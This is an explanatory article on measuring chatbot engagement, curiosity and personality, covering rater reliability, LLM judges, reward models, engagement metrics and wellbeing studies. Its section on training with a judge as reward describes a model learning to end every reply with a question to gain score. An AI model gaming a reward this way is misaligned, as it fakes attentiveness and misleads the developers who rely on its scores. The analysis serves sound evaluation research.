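# The validity of human and AI ratings of engagement, curiosity and personality in language models

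## What would make a rating of engagement, curiosity or personality valid?

Developers can check some of a language model's work, such as arithmetic and code, against known answers or tests. They have no such check for whether a reply is engaging, whether a model seems curious or what personality it seems to have. Instead, they collect ratings from people, from other language models or from records of what users did, and turn them into numbers. They use these numbers to choose between models, report progress and train the next model. Psychologists have worked since the early twentieth century on how to tell whether a number of this kind means what its label suggests.

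Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she repotted a basil plant yesterday and its leaves have gone limp. The chatbot replies that the move probably damaged the roots, advises her to water the plant once and keep it out of direct sun for a few days, and asks whether the new pot has a drainage hole. A rater reads the exchange and scores the chatbot 4 out of 5 for engagement.

Someone who reports that 4 could be claiming only that this rater liked the reply, or that most readers would like it, that the user will answer the question about the drainage hole, that she will come back to the chatbot next week, or that the model behind the reply is more engaging than a rival that scored 3. Some of these claims can be true when others are false. For example, the user may get the advice she needed for her basil and never return to the chatbot, which is a good outcome for her but a poor one if engagement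 is measured by counting messages. The 4 can be good evidence for one of these claims and nearly worthless for another, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

### From a word to a number

Psychologists use the term *construct* for a quality that they cannot observe directly but hope to measure with a score. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, described it as an attribute that investigators assume people have and show in their test performance. One of their examples is proneness to anxiety, which a psychologist infers from sweating palms and questionnaire answers. The idea needs little extension to include chatbots, since Messick's 1994 lecture *Validity of Psychological Assessment* used the word "score" broadly enough to cover attributes of objects and institutions, such as the quality of artistic products. So one can ask whether a rating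 of a model's curiosity is valid without first settling whether the model has an inner life.

An *operationalisation* is the concrete question, count or procedure that stands in for the construct, such as "How engaging was this reply, from 1 to 5?" or the number of messages the user sends afterwards. An explicit definition of the construct should come first, but people often skip it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the sort social scientists have long dealt with, and they adapt a four-level scheme from the social sciences. The first level is the background concept, the loose set of meanings people attach to a word. For engagement, these include attention, enjoyment, wanting to go on, time spent and possibly compulsion. The second level is the systematised concept, an explicit definition tied to things one can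 observe. Engagement might be defined as how far a reply gives an adult reader reasons to continue, as shown by specific questions and by new information that bears on the user's problem. The third level is the instruments (the wording, the scale, the instructions, the choice of raters and the rule for combining their answers), and the fourth is the measurements they produce, such as a rating of 4.

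Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, offered only a broad definition of a stereotype, so crowdworkers had to rely on their own ideas, including about whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one. A rater asked to score "engagement" on a five-point scale with no definition has the same problem. If a developer writes the definition down separately, a user or a psychologist can object to it without having to understand the scoring code, for example by asking whether compulsion counts as engagement.

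Ratings are usually either pointwise or pairwise. In pointwise rating, the rater gives a number to a single reply or conversation. In pairwise rating, the rater sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. Pairwise raters don't have to decide what a score of 4 means, but their choices give no absolute score, since the livelier of two dull replies still wins. A model's *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the rater prefers its output. It depends heavily on the opponent, so 70% against a weak model may be a worse result than 45% against a strong one.

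The rater can also be an *LLM judge*, a large language model that a developer prompts or trains to score models' outputs. The developer gives it the user's message, one or two replies and a set of criteria, and a script turns the judge's verdict into a number. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, studied a typical example, Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from real users. In their version, the judge compares each answer with that of a fixed base model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. It then gives an overall verdict on a five-step scale, from one answer being much better to the other being much better, which the researchers convert to a score from 1 to 5. LLM judges are attractive because they can score thousands of replies in the time a person needs for a few dozen.

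### Whether two raters would give the same 4

*Reliability* is the extent to which repeated or parallel ratings of the same thing agree. The rater who gave the basil reply a 4 might have given it a 3 on another afternoon, and a colleague might have given it a 2. The *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines reliability as the consistency of measurements when someone repeats the procedure on a population of individuals or groups. The Standards are guidance that three American associations, for education research, psychology and measurement, have published together since 1966, according to *Testing Standards* from the National Council on Measurement in Education, one of the three.

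Reporting agreement between raters as a percentage, the obvious method, can make it look much better than it is. Suppose two raters read the same 100 chats and mark each one as engaging or not. Each rater marks 85 as engaging, and they agree on 80 of the 100. They must then have both marked 75 chats as engaging and 5 as not engaging, and disagreed on the other 20.

| | Rater B: engaging | Rater B: not engaging | Total |
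|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: engaging | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Rater A: not engaging | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Agreement of 80% sounds respectable. But two raters who each said "engaging" 85% of the time and had no common view at all of which chats deserved it would still agree often. They would both say "engaging" in 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 of cases and both say "not engaging" in 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, which makes 0.745 by chance. Cohen's kappa, which Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, trace to a proposal of 1960, measures how far two raters get beyond that level, as a share of the distance they could have gone:

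$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.745}{1 - 0.745} \approx 0.22$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.22 is weak. The table shows that of the 15 chats rater A found unengaging, rater B agreed on only 5. The ratings would therefore be little help to a developer trying to find dull conversations.

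Kappa depends on the mix of cases. If each rater had marked 50 chats as engaging and they had again agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.60. Comparing kappas between a set of mostly good chats and a mixed set is therefore risky. Sets of mostly good chats are probably common, since most replies from a current chatbot are at least passable.

In its original form, kappa suits two raters and unordered categories. On a scale from 1 to 5, it counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 as heavily as one between 1 and 5. Two related measures are common, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) and Krippendorff's alpha. The ICC estimates the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the chats rather than from differences between raters or noise. It can be calculated for a single rater or for the average of several, and the value for the average is always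 higher. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and the researcher can choose how heavily to count near misses.

None of these figures shows that the raters are judging the right thing. Two people who both like long replies will largely agree on which replies are engaging, and an LLM judge can return the same wrong verdict every time.

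### The ceiling that noise puts on a correlation

Low reliability has a further cost, because it limits how well anything else can match the ratings. Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, credits the psychologist Charles Spearman with showing, in 1904, how to correct a correlation for measurement error. A few years later Spearman (1910), in *Correlation Calculated from Faulty Data*, restated the problem: the apparent correspondence between two series of measurements depends largely on the size of their accidental errors. In modern notation,

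$$r_{xy} = \rho\,\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

where $r_{xy}$ is the correlation a researcher can expect to observe, $\rho$ is the correlation between the two quantities without their errors, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root gives an estimate of $\rho$. This is the *correction for attenuation*.

If human ratings of engagement have a reliability of 0.49, even an error-free score that perfectly tracked the quality behind them would be expected to correlate with them at only √0.49 = 0.70, which is the ceiling for any score. An LLM judge whose scores correlate with the ratings at 0.42 has reached 60% of that ceiling, so comparing 0.42 with a maximum of 1 understates how well the judge tracks the quality. If the judge's scores are noisy too, with a reliability of 0.81, the ceiling falls to √(0.49 × 0.81) = 0.63,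 and 0.42 is two thirds of it.

Using more raters per chat raises the ceiling, while rating more chats only makes the estimate more precise. Under the usual assumptions, the average of $k$ raters has reliability $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$, where $r$ is the reliability of one rater. Three raters at 0.49 therefore give an average with a reliability of about 0.74 and a ceiling of about 0.86.

The correction is easy to misuse, though. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* relays cautions that it does not improve the measures or their predictive power, and that a corrected correlation is not comparable with an uncorrected one. The correction can help distinguish a correlation that is low because of noise from one that is low because the two things have little to do with each other. In the example, a judge at 60% of the ceiling still misses much of what the human raters share. The formula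 also assumes that the errors on the two sides are unrelated. If length sways both the people and the judge, that shared error raises the observed correlation, and the correction then inflates a number that was already too high.

### Evidence about what the number measures

*Validity* is the extent to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct, for a stated use. The 2014 edition of the Standards, quoted in Austin et al. (2025), has a similar definition that includes theory as well as evidence. Messick describes two ways a score can go wrong, and thinks both occur in every assessment. In *construct underrepresentation*, the measure is too narrow. For example, if a developer's idea of engagement includes holding someone's interest over forty messages, a rating of one reply about basil misses that part. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, the score is affected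 by something outside the construct, as when raters give an extra point for exclamation marks.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between methods as different as possible, with a continuum between them. Running one LLM judge twice tests reliability. Comparing its scores with what users did next is much closer to a test of validity. Comparing two LLM judges with the same instructions falls somewhere between, and is probably closer to a test of reliability even if different companies made the judges.

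Agreement between unlike methods is *convergent evidence*. It should be paired with *discriminant evidence*, which is a low correlation with measures of things that the construct is supposed to differ from. Austin describes a good example of both. Researchers who had built a questionnaire on truthful communication chose 32 other scales and wrote down in advance what each correlation ought to be. In a sample of 525 people, the correlation was 0.61 with a scale of honesty (they had predicted 0.58), 0.00 with one of openness (predicted 0.10) and −0.45 with one of habitual bullshitting (predicted −0.48). Austin and his colleagues complain that researchers usually collect the correlations first, then look them over and declare that they fit. For an engagement rating, one might predict in advance a correlation of about 0.5 with whether users reply and of no more than 0.1 with the length of the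 text.

Ratings have a long record of failing tests of discriminant validity. In 1920 the psychologist E. L. Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices correlated at 0.63, which he thought absurdly high. A good general impression of a teacher was raising the ratings of each specific trait, a pattern known as the halo effect. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from the 1930s in which schoolchildren judged one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school. The four judgments correlated with each other at between 0.63 and 0.78. When the researchers measured the same traits with a word-association test, the test score for each trait correlated with the children's ratings of that trait at no more than 0.16. LLM judges can show the same high correlations between criteria. In the Arena-Hard Auto study, Feuer and colleagues found correlations above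 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, averaged over four judges that are now some way behind the leading models. When correlations are that high, a separate score for style adds almost nothing to the score for correctness.

Even a modest correlation with something a test should not measure sets a minimum on how much of the test's variation is irrelevant. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a supposed test of creativity that correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. If creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in the test is irrelevant to creativity. A correlation of 0.60 with a laboratory task that does require creativity suggests, more tentatively, that at least 36% is relevant. The relevant share therefore lies between 36% and 84%. The same calculation applies to a rating of engagement that correlates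 with reply length, provided that the developer has said beforehand that length is not part of engagement.

Engineers tend to look first for *criterion evidence*, which is the correlation between a score and an outside measure used to check it, called the criterion. The evidence is *predictive* if the criterion comes later (does a rating of 4 predict that the user will return next week?) and *concurrent* if both come at about the same time. Criterion evidence works well when the criterion is the very thing the developer cares about. If a company only wants to know how many users return, a rating that predicts returns is useful whatever else it reflects.

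Checking a rating against a criterion works much less well when the criterion is another attempt to measure the same elusive quality, as it usually is when developers check an LLM judge against human ratings. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who tries to measure compulsive rigidity by whether patients count dots in a drawing, and who checks the result against a psychiatrist's opinion. The psychiatrist called one patient rigid partly because he straightened a desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl argue that the psychiatrist's opinion shouldn't outrank the dot test unless someone has already shown that the psychiatrist's method is better, and that a correlation between the two is best read as a sign that both reflect something in common.

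A measure can become more trustworthy than the criterion first used to validate it. People first trusted mercury thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot to the touch. They came to trust thermometers over touch because different observers got similar readings, melting points came out nearly the same from one sample to the next, and physicists eventually had a theory of heat that explained why mercury expands. An AI judge that disagrees with its human raters is therefore not necessarily wrong, but a developer who claims that the judge is more accurate than the raters needs similar evidence.

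### Fit for one use and unfit for another

Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Similarly, the first of Kane's eight principles in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* is that one validates a proposed interpretation or use. Wallach and colleagues apply this to AI systems, arguing that a measure with good evidence behind it in one context needs fresh scrutiny in another.

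Messick reports the complaint that including values and social consequences in validity makes the concept too broad, and it is fair to say that what a score means and whether anyone should act on it are separate questions. He replies that values are already part of what scores mean. His distinction between harm caused by a flaw in the measure and harm that follows from a sound measure matters more here. If a judge gives high engagement scores for flattery, the measure is flawed. But if the judge correctly identifies what keeps people talking, and a company uses it to keep lonely users up late at night, the measure may be valid and the harm comes from the company's decision to use it that way.

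For chatbots, the most important change of use is from comparing models to training them. Developers train a *reward model* on preferences or on user signals, such as a thumbs-up, to give higher scores to the replies that people preferred. In a common version, it learns a score $r$ for each reply such that the probability of a person preferring A to B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, so equal scores mean even odds. In *reinforcement learning*, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely, over many rounds. An LLM judge can also supply the reward directly.

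Suppose that a judge of engagement adds half a point to any reply that ends in a question, whatever the question. A developer uses it to compare two finished models, each of which ends 60% of its replies that way. Both gain 0.3 points on average, so the bias doesn't affect their ranking. The developer then trains one of the models with the same judge as the reward. The bias now matters, because the model can gain another 0.2 points on average by ending every reply with a question.

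Cronbach and Meehl use an example from the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen. If coaching raises a pupil's test score and also improves their schoolwork, the rise is evidence that the test measures intellectual functioning. If coaching raises only the score, the test is a poor measure of it. The same check applies to a rating used as a reward in training. Before training, a question about the drainage hole in a plant's pot was a sign that the chatbot had attended to the plant. If the trained model ends every reply with a question, even when the user says goodnight, its questions are a result of coaching and no longer a sign of attention.

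## How is engagement turned into a number?

The user with the limp basil could rate the chat herself. A stranger could read and rate it, or the company could check whether she answered the question about the drainage hole and came back the next day. Researchers use "engagement" for all of these. *Rated engagingness* is a user's or reader's opinion of a reply or conversation. *Behavioural engagement* is what users do, such as returning or sending more messages.

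### Asking the person who had the conversation

See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, split the user's opinion into eight questions. Crowdworkers chatted for six turns with a partner, each side playing a short invented character, and then filled in the questionnaire. More than 100 crowdworkers rated each of 28 versions of a chatbot, and some chatted with another person for comparison. Four of the questions bear directly on engagement:

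- Enjoyment: "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?", from "not at all" to "a lot". The researchers reported this answer as the engagingness score.
- Interest: how interesting or boring the conversation was.
- Inquisitiveness: how much the partner tried to get to know the rater, from "didn't ask about me at all" to "asked about me too much".
- Listening: how much the partner seemed to pay attention to what the rater said.

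The other four covered repetition, fluency, making sense and whether the partner seemed human. See and colleagues treated enjoyment and humanness as measures of overall quality, and changed the chatbot one feature at a time to learn which narrower qualities went with them. To control its questions, they trained it with an extra input that set how often its replies should contain a question mark, and had people rate it at six settings. The table gives the average scores out of 4, before statistical adjustment. The question rate in the last row comes from human chats in the dataset's validation set, not from the rated conversations.

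| Replies containing a question | Enjoyment | Interest | Inquisitiveness | Listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2.92 | 2.85 | 2.48 | 3.29 |
| 17.3% | 2.94 | 2.85 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| 48.9% | 2.88 | 2.82 | 2.55 | 3.37 |
| 65.7% | 3.07 | 2.97 | 2.75 | 3.23 |
| 79.7% | 2.90 | 2.72 | 2.71 | 3.12 |
| 99.5% | 2.84 | 2.83 | 2.94 | 3.18 |
| Human partner (28.8%) | 3.31 | 3.23 | 2.63 | 3.64 |

Enjoyment scores peaked when about two thirds of the replies contained a question, more than twice the rate in the human chats. Listening scores peaked at a lower rate of questions, so a developer who tuned this chatbot for enjoyment would have picked a slightly worse listener. The differences are small, though. Individual enjoyment ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.9. With about 100 raters per version, the gap of 0.19 between the 48.9% and 65.7% settings is only about one and a half times its standard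 error. See and colleagues also adjusted the scores for harsh and lenient raters, and the 65.7% setting still scored highest.

The inquisitiveness average is hard to interpret because the best answer is the third of four, "asked about me a good amount". An average of 3 could mean that everyone chose that answer, or that half the raters found the chatbot incurious and half found it nosy. The version that asked a question in almost every reply averaged 2.94, which looks close to ideal, and only 11.9% of its raters said it asked too much. But the instructions had told everyone to get to know their partner, and See and colleagues warn that people may tolerate fewer questions in ordinary conversation.

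Enjoyment and interest were almost the same measure, at least for comparing chatbots. Across the 28 versions, average enjoyment ranged from 2.10 to 3.07, and average interest was always within 0.23 of it. The version that people enjoyed most scored 3.07 for enjoyment, not far below the human partners' 3.31, but only 2.42 for humanness, compared with their 3.40. These chatbots were tiny by current standards, so the scores don't indicate what today's models can do. They do show that people can enjoy talking to something they take for a machine, and that "overall quality" can mean at least two things.

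See and colleagues expected chatbots that used rarer words to seem more interesting, but the interest scores hardly changed. Two such versions scored 3.06 and 3.00, against 2.96 for the version without the change. The researchers then showed crowdworkers pairs of the finished conversations and asked which speaker was more interesting to talk to. The two versions with rarer words won 84.1% and 75.5% of roughly 300 comparisons each. The researchers suggest that raters use an interest scale in different ways, and that the people chatting may have rated the task rather than the chatbot.

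Choosing between these explanations is difficult because the second test changed several things at once. Its raters read the chats instead of taking part, compared two chats instead of scoring one, and judged a speaker instead of a conversation. A developer could have reported either result as the chatbot's "interestingness".

### Asking someone who reads it

Readers can rate conversations that have already taken place, including one reply at a time. In *ENDEX* (2022), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles and Dartmouth College gave annotators a message and the reply to it, and asked whether the reply expressed engagement. Their instructions counted a reply as engaging if it met at least one of these conditions:

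1. It offered emotional or informative interaction.
2. It used interesting language, such as a joke or a rhetorical device.
3. It actively sought conversation, for example by asking a good question.

Replies counted as non-engaging if they were generic, made no sense, amounted to talking to oneself, or were plain and didn't invite an answer. The instructions gave "You are a god and I love you" as an example of an engaging reply and "You are most welcome" as a non-engaging one.

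A reply has to meet only "at least one" of the criteria to count as engaging. The chatbot's reply about the basil meets two, with its advice and its question. A joke about dead houseplants would also qualify, even if the user learned nothing about her own plant. Some replies fit both lists, such as a witty one in which the chatbot talks only about itself. The annotators reached only fair agreement, perhaps because the definition is so loose.

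In *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, Liang and Li (2021) reviewed 105 conference papers from 2016 to 2020 that used human ratings of chatbots. They found more than 27 criteria, some of them undefined. They grouped the criteria by similarities in their definitions and put engagement and interestingness in the same group, which covers a person's experience of the chatbot. This fits the near-identical scores for enjoyment and interest that See and colleagues collected. But Liang and Li put informativeness in a second group and emotion in a third, while under the *ENDEX* instructions either one is enough to make a reply engaging. Two papers can therefore report different engagingness scores for the same chatbot just because they define engagingness differently.

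The main purpose of *ENDEX* was to replace the annotators with a trained model. The researchers collected about 80,000 Reddit posts and labelled them automatically by how other people had reacted. They combined four signs of engagement: the number of replies, the votes, how detailed the replies were (and whether their writers had gone back to edit them), and how much positive emotion they contained. Because a post with 100 replies is not 100 times as engaging as a post with one, they converted each of the first three counts $x$ into

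$$\frac{x}{x+\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the median count. The median number of replies was 1, so a post with one reply gets 0.5 and a post with 100 gets 0.99, leaving aside a further correction for the popularity of the thread. The researchers kept only the posts whose total was well above or well below average, and trained a language model to tell the two kinds apart from the text alone. What looks like a reader's opinion is in this case a prediction of how people on Reddit would behave.

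How well the predictions matched human ratings varied between test sets. One version of the model had an average correlation of 0.60 with the ratings in one set and 0.23 in another. In the second set, a simple rule that checked whether the reply asked a question had a linear correlation of 0.32, higher than any of the trained models. In the first set, the same rule had a correlation of only 0.07. So a judge that does little more than check for questions could seem fairly good or nearly useless, depending on which set of rated chats a developer used to test it.

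### One reply or the whole conversation

Rating each reply separately can miss problems that only show across a conversation. *DynSess* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that ends every reply to a distressed user with another question. A rater who sees one reply at a time would find each question attentive and give it a high score, but someone who reads the whole exchange would notice that the chatbot follows a template and takes no account of how the user is feeling.

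That chatbot is only an illustration, but See and colleagues measured a similar problem. In the simplest version of their chatbot, 46.9% of the two-word sequences repeated something from its own earlier replies, compared with 4.7% in human chats. Within a single reply, it repeated itself slightly less than people did, so a rater who saw each reply alone could not have noticed the repetition across replies. When the researchers suppressed this repetition, average enjoyment rose from 2.35 to 2.89, a far bigger gain than they got from adjusting how often the chatbot asked questions.

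Zhang and colleagues tested how much the unit of judgment matters for chatbots that role-play characters such as Batman. Three professional annotators held live 50-turn conversations with five chatbots, across eight characters, and rated them on four qualities. The researchers checked how often an LLM judge put a pair of chatbots in the same order as the annotators had, which random guessing would match half the time.

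| Quality | Whole session, with checklist | Whole session, no checklist | One reply at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive ability | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Human-likeness | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Role consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Contextual coherence | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

On interactive ability, the quality closest to engagement, judging one reply at a time did worse than guessing. The judge tended to prefer the chatbots that people liked less after long conversations. Zhang and colleagues compare its 0.20 with 0.83, but the reply-by-reply judge apparently also lacked the checklist used to get 0.83, so the fairer comparison is with 0.73, the figure without the checklist. Five chatbots make only ten pairs, which is too few for the exact figures to be reliable. Still, the drop is much larger for interactive ability than for the other qualities, as one would expect if a chatbot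 can seem engaging in every reply but become tiresome over fifty.

The checklist also changes how the score comes about. The judge reads the whole session and picks out which behaviours on a list occurred, and a formula then adds or subtracts points for each:

$$s = b + \sum_{c} w_c$$

Here $b$ is a neutral starting score, $w_c$ is the positive or negative weight of behaviour $c$, and the result cannot go beyond the ends of the scale. Suppose that each of ten replies earns 4.5 out of 5 when a judge sees it alone, so that the average is 4.5. If the session score starts at 3, gains 0.5 because the chatbot remembered the user's news and loses 1.5 because it used the same template throughout, the result is 2. (Zhang and colleagues set the real weights with the help of sessions that people had rated.)

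The judge agreed with people most at around ten turns and slightly less in longer sessions. These automated sessions cannot show, at any length, whether a user would get bored and leave, because a second language model played the user for a fixed number of turns.

### Counting what users do

Companies can see from their logs which users leave. Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta measured engagement with successive versions of the model behind these characters. For each new version, Meta randomly assigned some users to the new model and others to the current one, then compared the two groups over seven days on two measures, the breadth and depth of engagement.

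Breadth is the average share of the test period in which a user was active:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{d_i}{D}$$

where $n$ is the number of users in the group, $d_i$ is the number of days on which user $i$ was active and $D$ is the length of the test in days. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who showed any:

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

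where $S_i$ is the user's total engagement over the week and $A_i$ is 1 if that total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Nie and colleagues call $S_i$ only an aggregate measure of engagement. The example below takes it to be the number of messages.

| User | Days active out of 7 | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 70 |
| Ben | 3 | 20 |
| Carla | 0 | 0 |
| Dev | 2 | 10 |

The four users have 12 active days out of a possible 28, so breadth is 12/28 ≈ 0.43. Three of them sent messages, 100 in total, so depth is 100/3 ≈ 33.3. Suppose Dev dislikes a new model so much that he doesn't use it. Breadth falls to 10/28 ≈ 0.36. Depth rises by 35%, to 90/2 = 45, even though nobody sent more messages and the total fell from 100 to 90.

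Even the fall in breadth depends on whether the analyst counts inactive users. If the analyst removes Dev from the group because he was inactive, breadth becomes 10/21 ≈ 0.48, and both measures improve because a user left. Nie and colleagues applied the same inclusion rules to both groups, which guards against dropping inactive users from only one of them. But depth still excludes inactive users by definition. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but the model then affects who stays active, and depth compares only those who did. Measuring messages per assigned user would avoid this problem. In the example, that figure falls from 25 to 22.5.

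Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch in July 2024 improved on the model they were tested against. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The version that gained 8.8% in breadth also gained 11.2% in depth. When both rise together, the gain in depth is less likely to come from losing light users.

Some of the gains had little to do with conversation. When Meta let users ask the characters for pictures, breadth was 1.7% higher than with a text-only version. This was a real increase in use of the product, but it is weak evidence that the model had become better to talk to.

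Developers can also link users' behaviour to individual replies. Meta recorded, among other things, whether the user wrote again within ten minutes and whether they gave a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues noticed that users often save their thumbs-up for the final answer instead of giving it to an early clarifying question. The question about the drainage hole would then get no credit for the good advice it made possible.

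### Whether more use means more benefit

Developers have a better case for these measures than critics of engagement tend to allow. Nie and colleagues point out that developers of social chatbots lack the objective benchmarks available for general assistants, and have vague goals and few chances to test their models on real users. A randomised test in a live product at least shows what large numbers of people freely chose to do, and a user who keeps coming back presumably benefits in some way.

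There is also some convergent evidence. Before the launch, people compared each version with the previous one and preferred the newer one in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons. Small tests of three of those versions with real users also showed gains in breadth and depth, although some results were uncertain enough to be consistent with no change.

Quality did not generally decline as engagement rose. The model broke its character's instructions in 26.6% of cases in the second version and 5.8% in the eighth, as rated by an LLM judge. Needless refusals on user traffic fell from over 20% in the first version to under 5% in the last. Users probably welcomed both changes, but Meta's team tracked these faults separately and worked to correct them. The results show that a developer can raise engagement and fix faults at the same time, but not whether engagement would have risen as much if the faults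 had stayed. None of these figures shows whether users benefited from the time they spent.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies by researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In one, a randomised trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers varied the model, including whether it used text or voice, and the instructions participants received. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. In the other study, they used automatic classifiers to look for emotional content in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and collected 4,076 survey replies from users.

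In both studies, very heavy users, such as the top tenth, showed more signs of emotional dependence and perceived less contact with other people. Most users had fairly neutral or practical conversations, and a small number had a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. In the trial, longer use and loneliness at the start were both associated with worse outcomes.

This is a reason for concern about behavioural engagement as a goal, but it doesn't prove that heavy use does harm. The researchers randomly assigned models and instructions but not hours of use, so people who were already lonely or prone to dependence may have chosen to chat for longer. The trial also linked voice models to better wellbeing after adjusting for time spent chatting. That finding has a weakness similar to that of depth, because the type of model may have affected how long people chatted.

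The survey results were milder. Phang and colleagues compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who had ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. The power users were slightly more likely to think of ChatGPT as a friend and reported slightly more distress when its voice or personality changed. Only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. However, the survey was voluntary, and people with the most troubled relationship to the chatbot may have been more or less likely to respond.

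In the trial, the classifiers checked each message and flagged the whole conversation if any message showed the sign they were looking for. A long conversation therefore had more chances of a false alarm than a short one, which could make heavy users look more emotional than they were. Phang and colleagues acknowledged this and ran a further analysis to correct for it.

If heavy use carries a risk for some people, depth is a poor measure to maximise, because the heaviest users contribute the most to it. In the example, Ana sent 70 of the 100 messages. If she sends 100 next week and the others change nothing, depth rises from 33.3 to 43.3, while breadth stays at 0.43 because she was already active every day. Depth rises by the same amount whether Ana is writing a novel with the chatbot's help or has stopped seeing her friends.

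Breadth is less affected by this because no user can be active on more than seven days in a week, but a user who got what she needed on the first day scores low on it.

A direct test would randomly assign people to the more or less engaging of two models and later ask both groups about their loneliness, their friendships and whether they were glad they had spent the time. Meta's comparisons already use random assignment, but they would need to include a questionnaire and probably run much longer than seven days.

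## How is a model's curiosity measured?

Researchers treat questions at the end of a model's reply as a sign of curiosity, much as psychologists have used question-asking as a stand-in for curiosity since the 1950s, though such questions can also keep a user chatting. In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) had annotators read a model's reply to a statement, such as one about the social rituals at Brazilian football matches, and mark whether the reply contained at least one information-seeking question. A reply with a question about popular traditions in Brazilian football passed. Another, in which the model claimed to be intrigued and then described the singing and dancing, failed because the model gave information instead of seeking it.

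This rule sensibly gives no credit for claiming to be intrigued, but it gives every question that passes the same credit. A plain count of question marks is cruder still, since a chatbot that added "Would you like me to continue?" to every reply would get a perfect score without showing any curiosity. The inquisitiveness item that See and colleagues used has a related weakness, because raters judge how much the chatbot tried to get to know them, regardless of the quality of its questions.

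### Which questions count as curious

Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, use a classification instead of a count. They define a model's curiosity as the observable behaviour of asking questions that reveal gaps in knowledge, seek explanations, examine assumptions or consider alternatives, and they make no claim about the model's inner states. Their scheme has six types of curious question, four ordinary types and two that they call problematic.

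| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Curious | Information gap | "What problem does it solve?" |
| Curious | Causal | "Why did this happen?" |
| Curious | Exploratory | "What else might explain this?" |
| Curious | Reflective | "What assumptions are you making?" |
| Curious | Perspective-taking | "How might they interpret this?" |
| Curious | Counterfactual | "What if the context changed?" |
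| Ordinary | Context request | "What topic should this be about?" |
| Ordinary | Clarification | "What do you mean by X?" |
| Ordinary | Task management | "What format should I use?" |
| Ordinary | Keeping the chat going | "Would you like me to continue?" |
| Problematic | Privacy probing | "Can you share personal details?" |
| Problematic | Leading or steering | "Isn't this clearly best?" |

The hardest distinction is between an information gap and a context request. Borah and colleagues count a question as curious if it asks about a substantive missing piece of the user's topic, reasoning or decision, and as ordinary if it asks only for what the model needs to do the task. Asking whether the basil's new pot has a drainage hole could count as either, because the answer might explain why the leaves went limp, but the chatbot also needs it to give the right advice.

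This boundary greatly affects the results, because information-gap questions are among the most common curious types. Yet the LLM judge's instructions, as printed in the paper's appendix, do not define them. The instructions list the other five curious types and a single "information request" type, described as asking for missing facts or context needed to continue. The judge has to decide separately whether such a request opens or resolves a gap in knowledge, and that decision is very open to interpretation.

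### How often models ask them

Borah and colleagues applied the scheme to four public collections of conversations: WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, ShareGPT and OASST1. In the first three, people talked to language models. In OASST1, human contributors wrote the assistant's side as well as the user's, so it serves only as a comparison.

The researchers first used a set of rules to extract anything that looked like a question from the assistant's replies and remove obvious false alarms, such as questions inside computer code. They then used gpt-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to classify whether the assistant was really asking the user something in each remaining passage and, if so, what type of question it was. The model was also given the full reply and the user's previous message. This step matters because chatbots often write quizzes, interviews and fictional dialogue, which can contain questions that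 the assistant isn't really asking the user, such as a story character's "What should we do now?"

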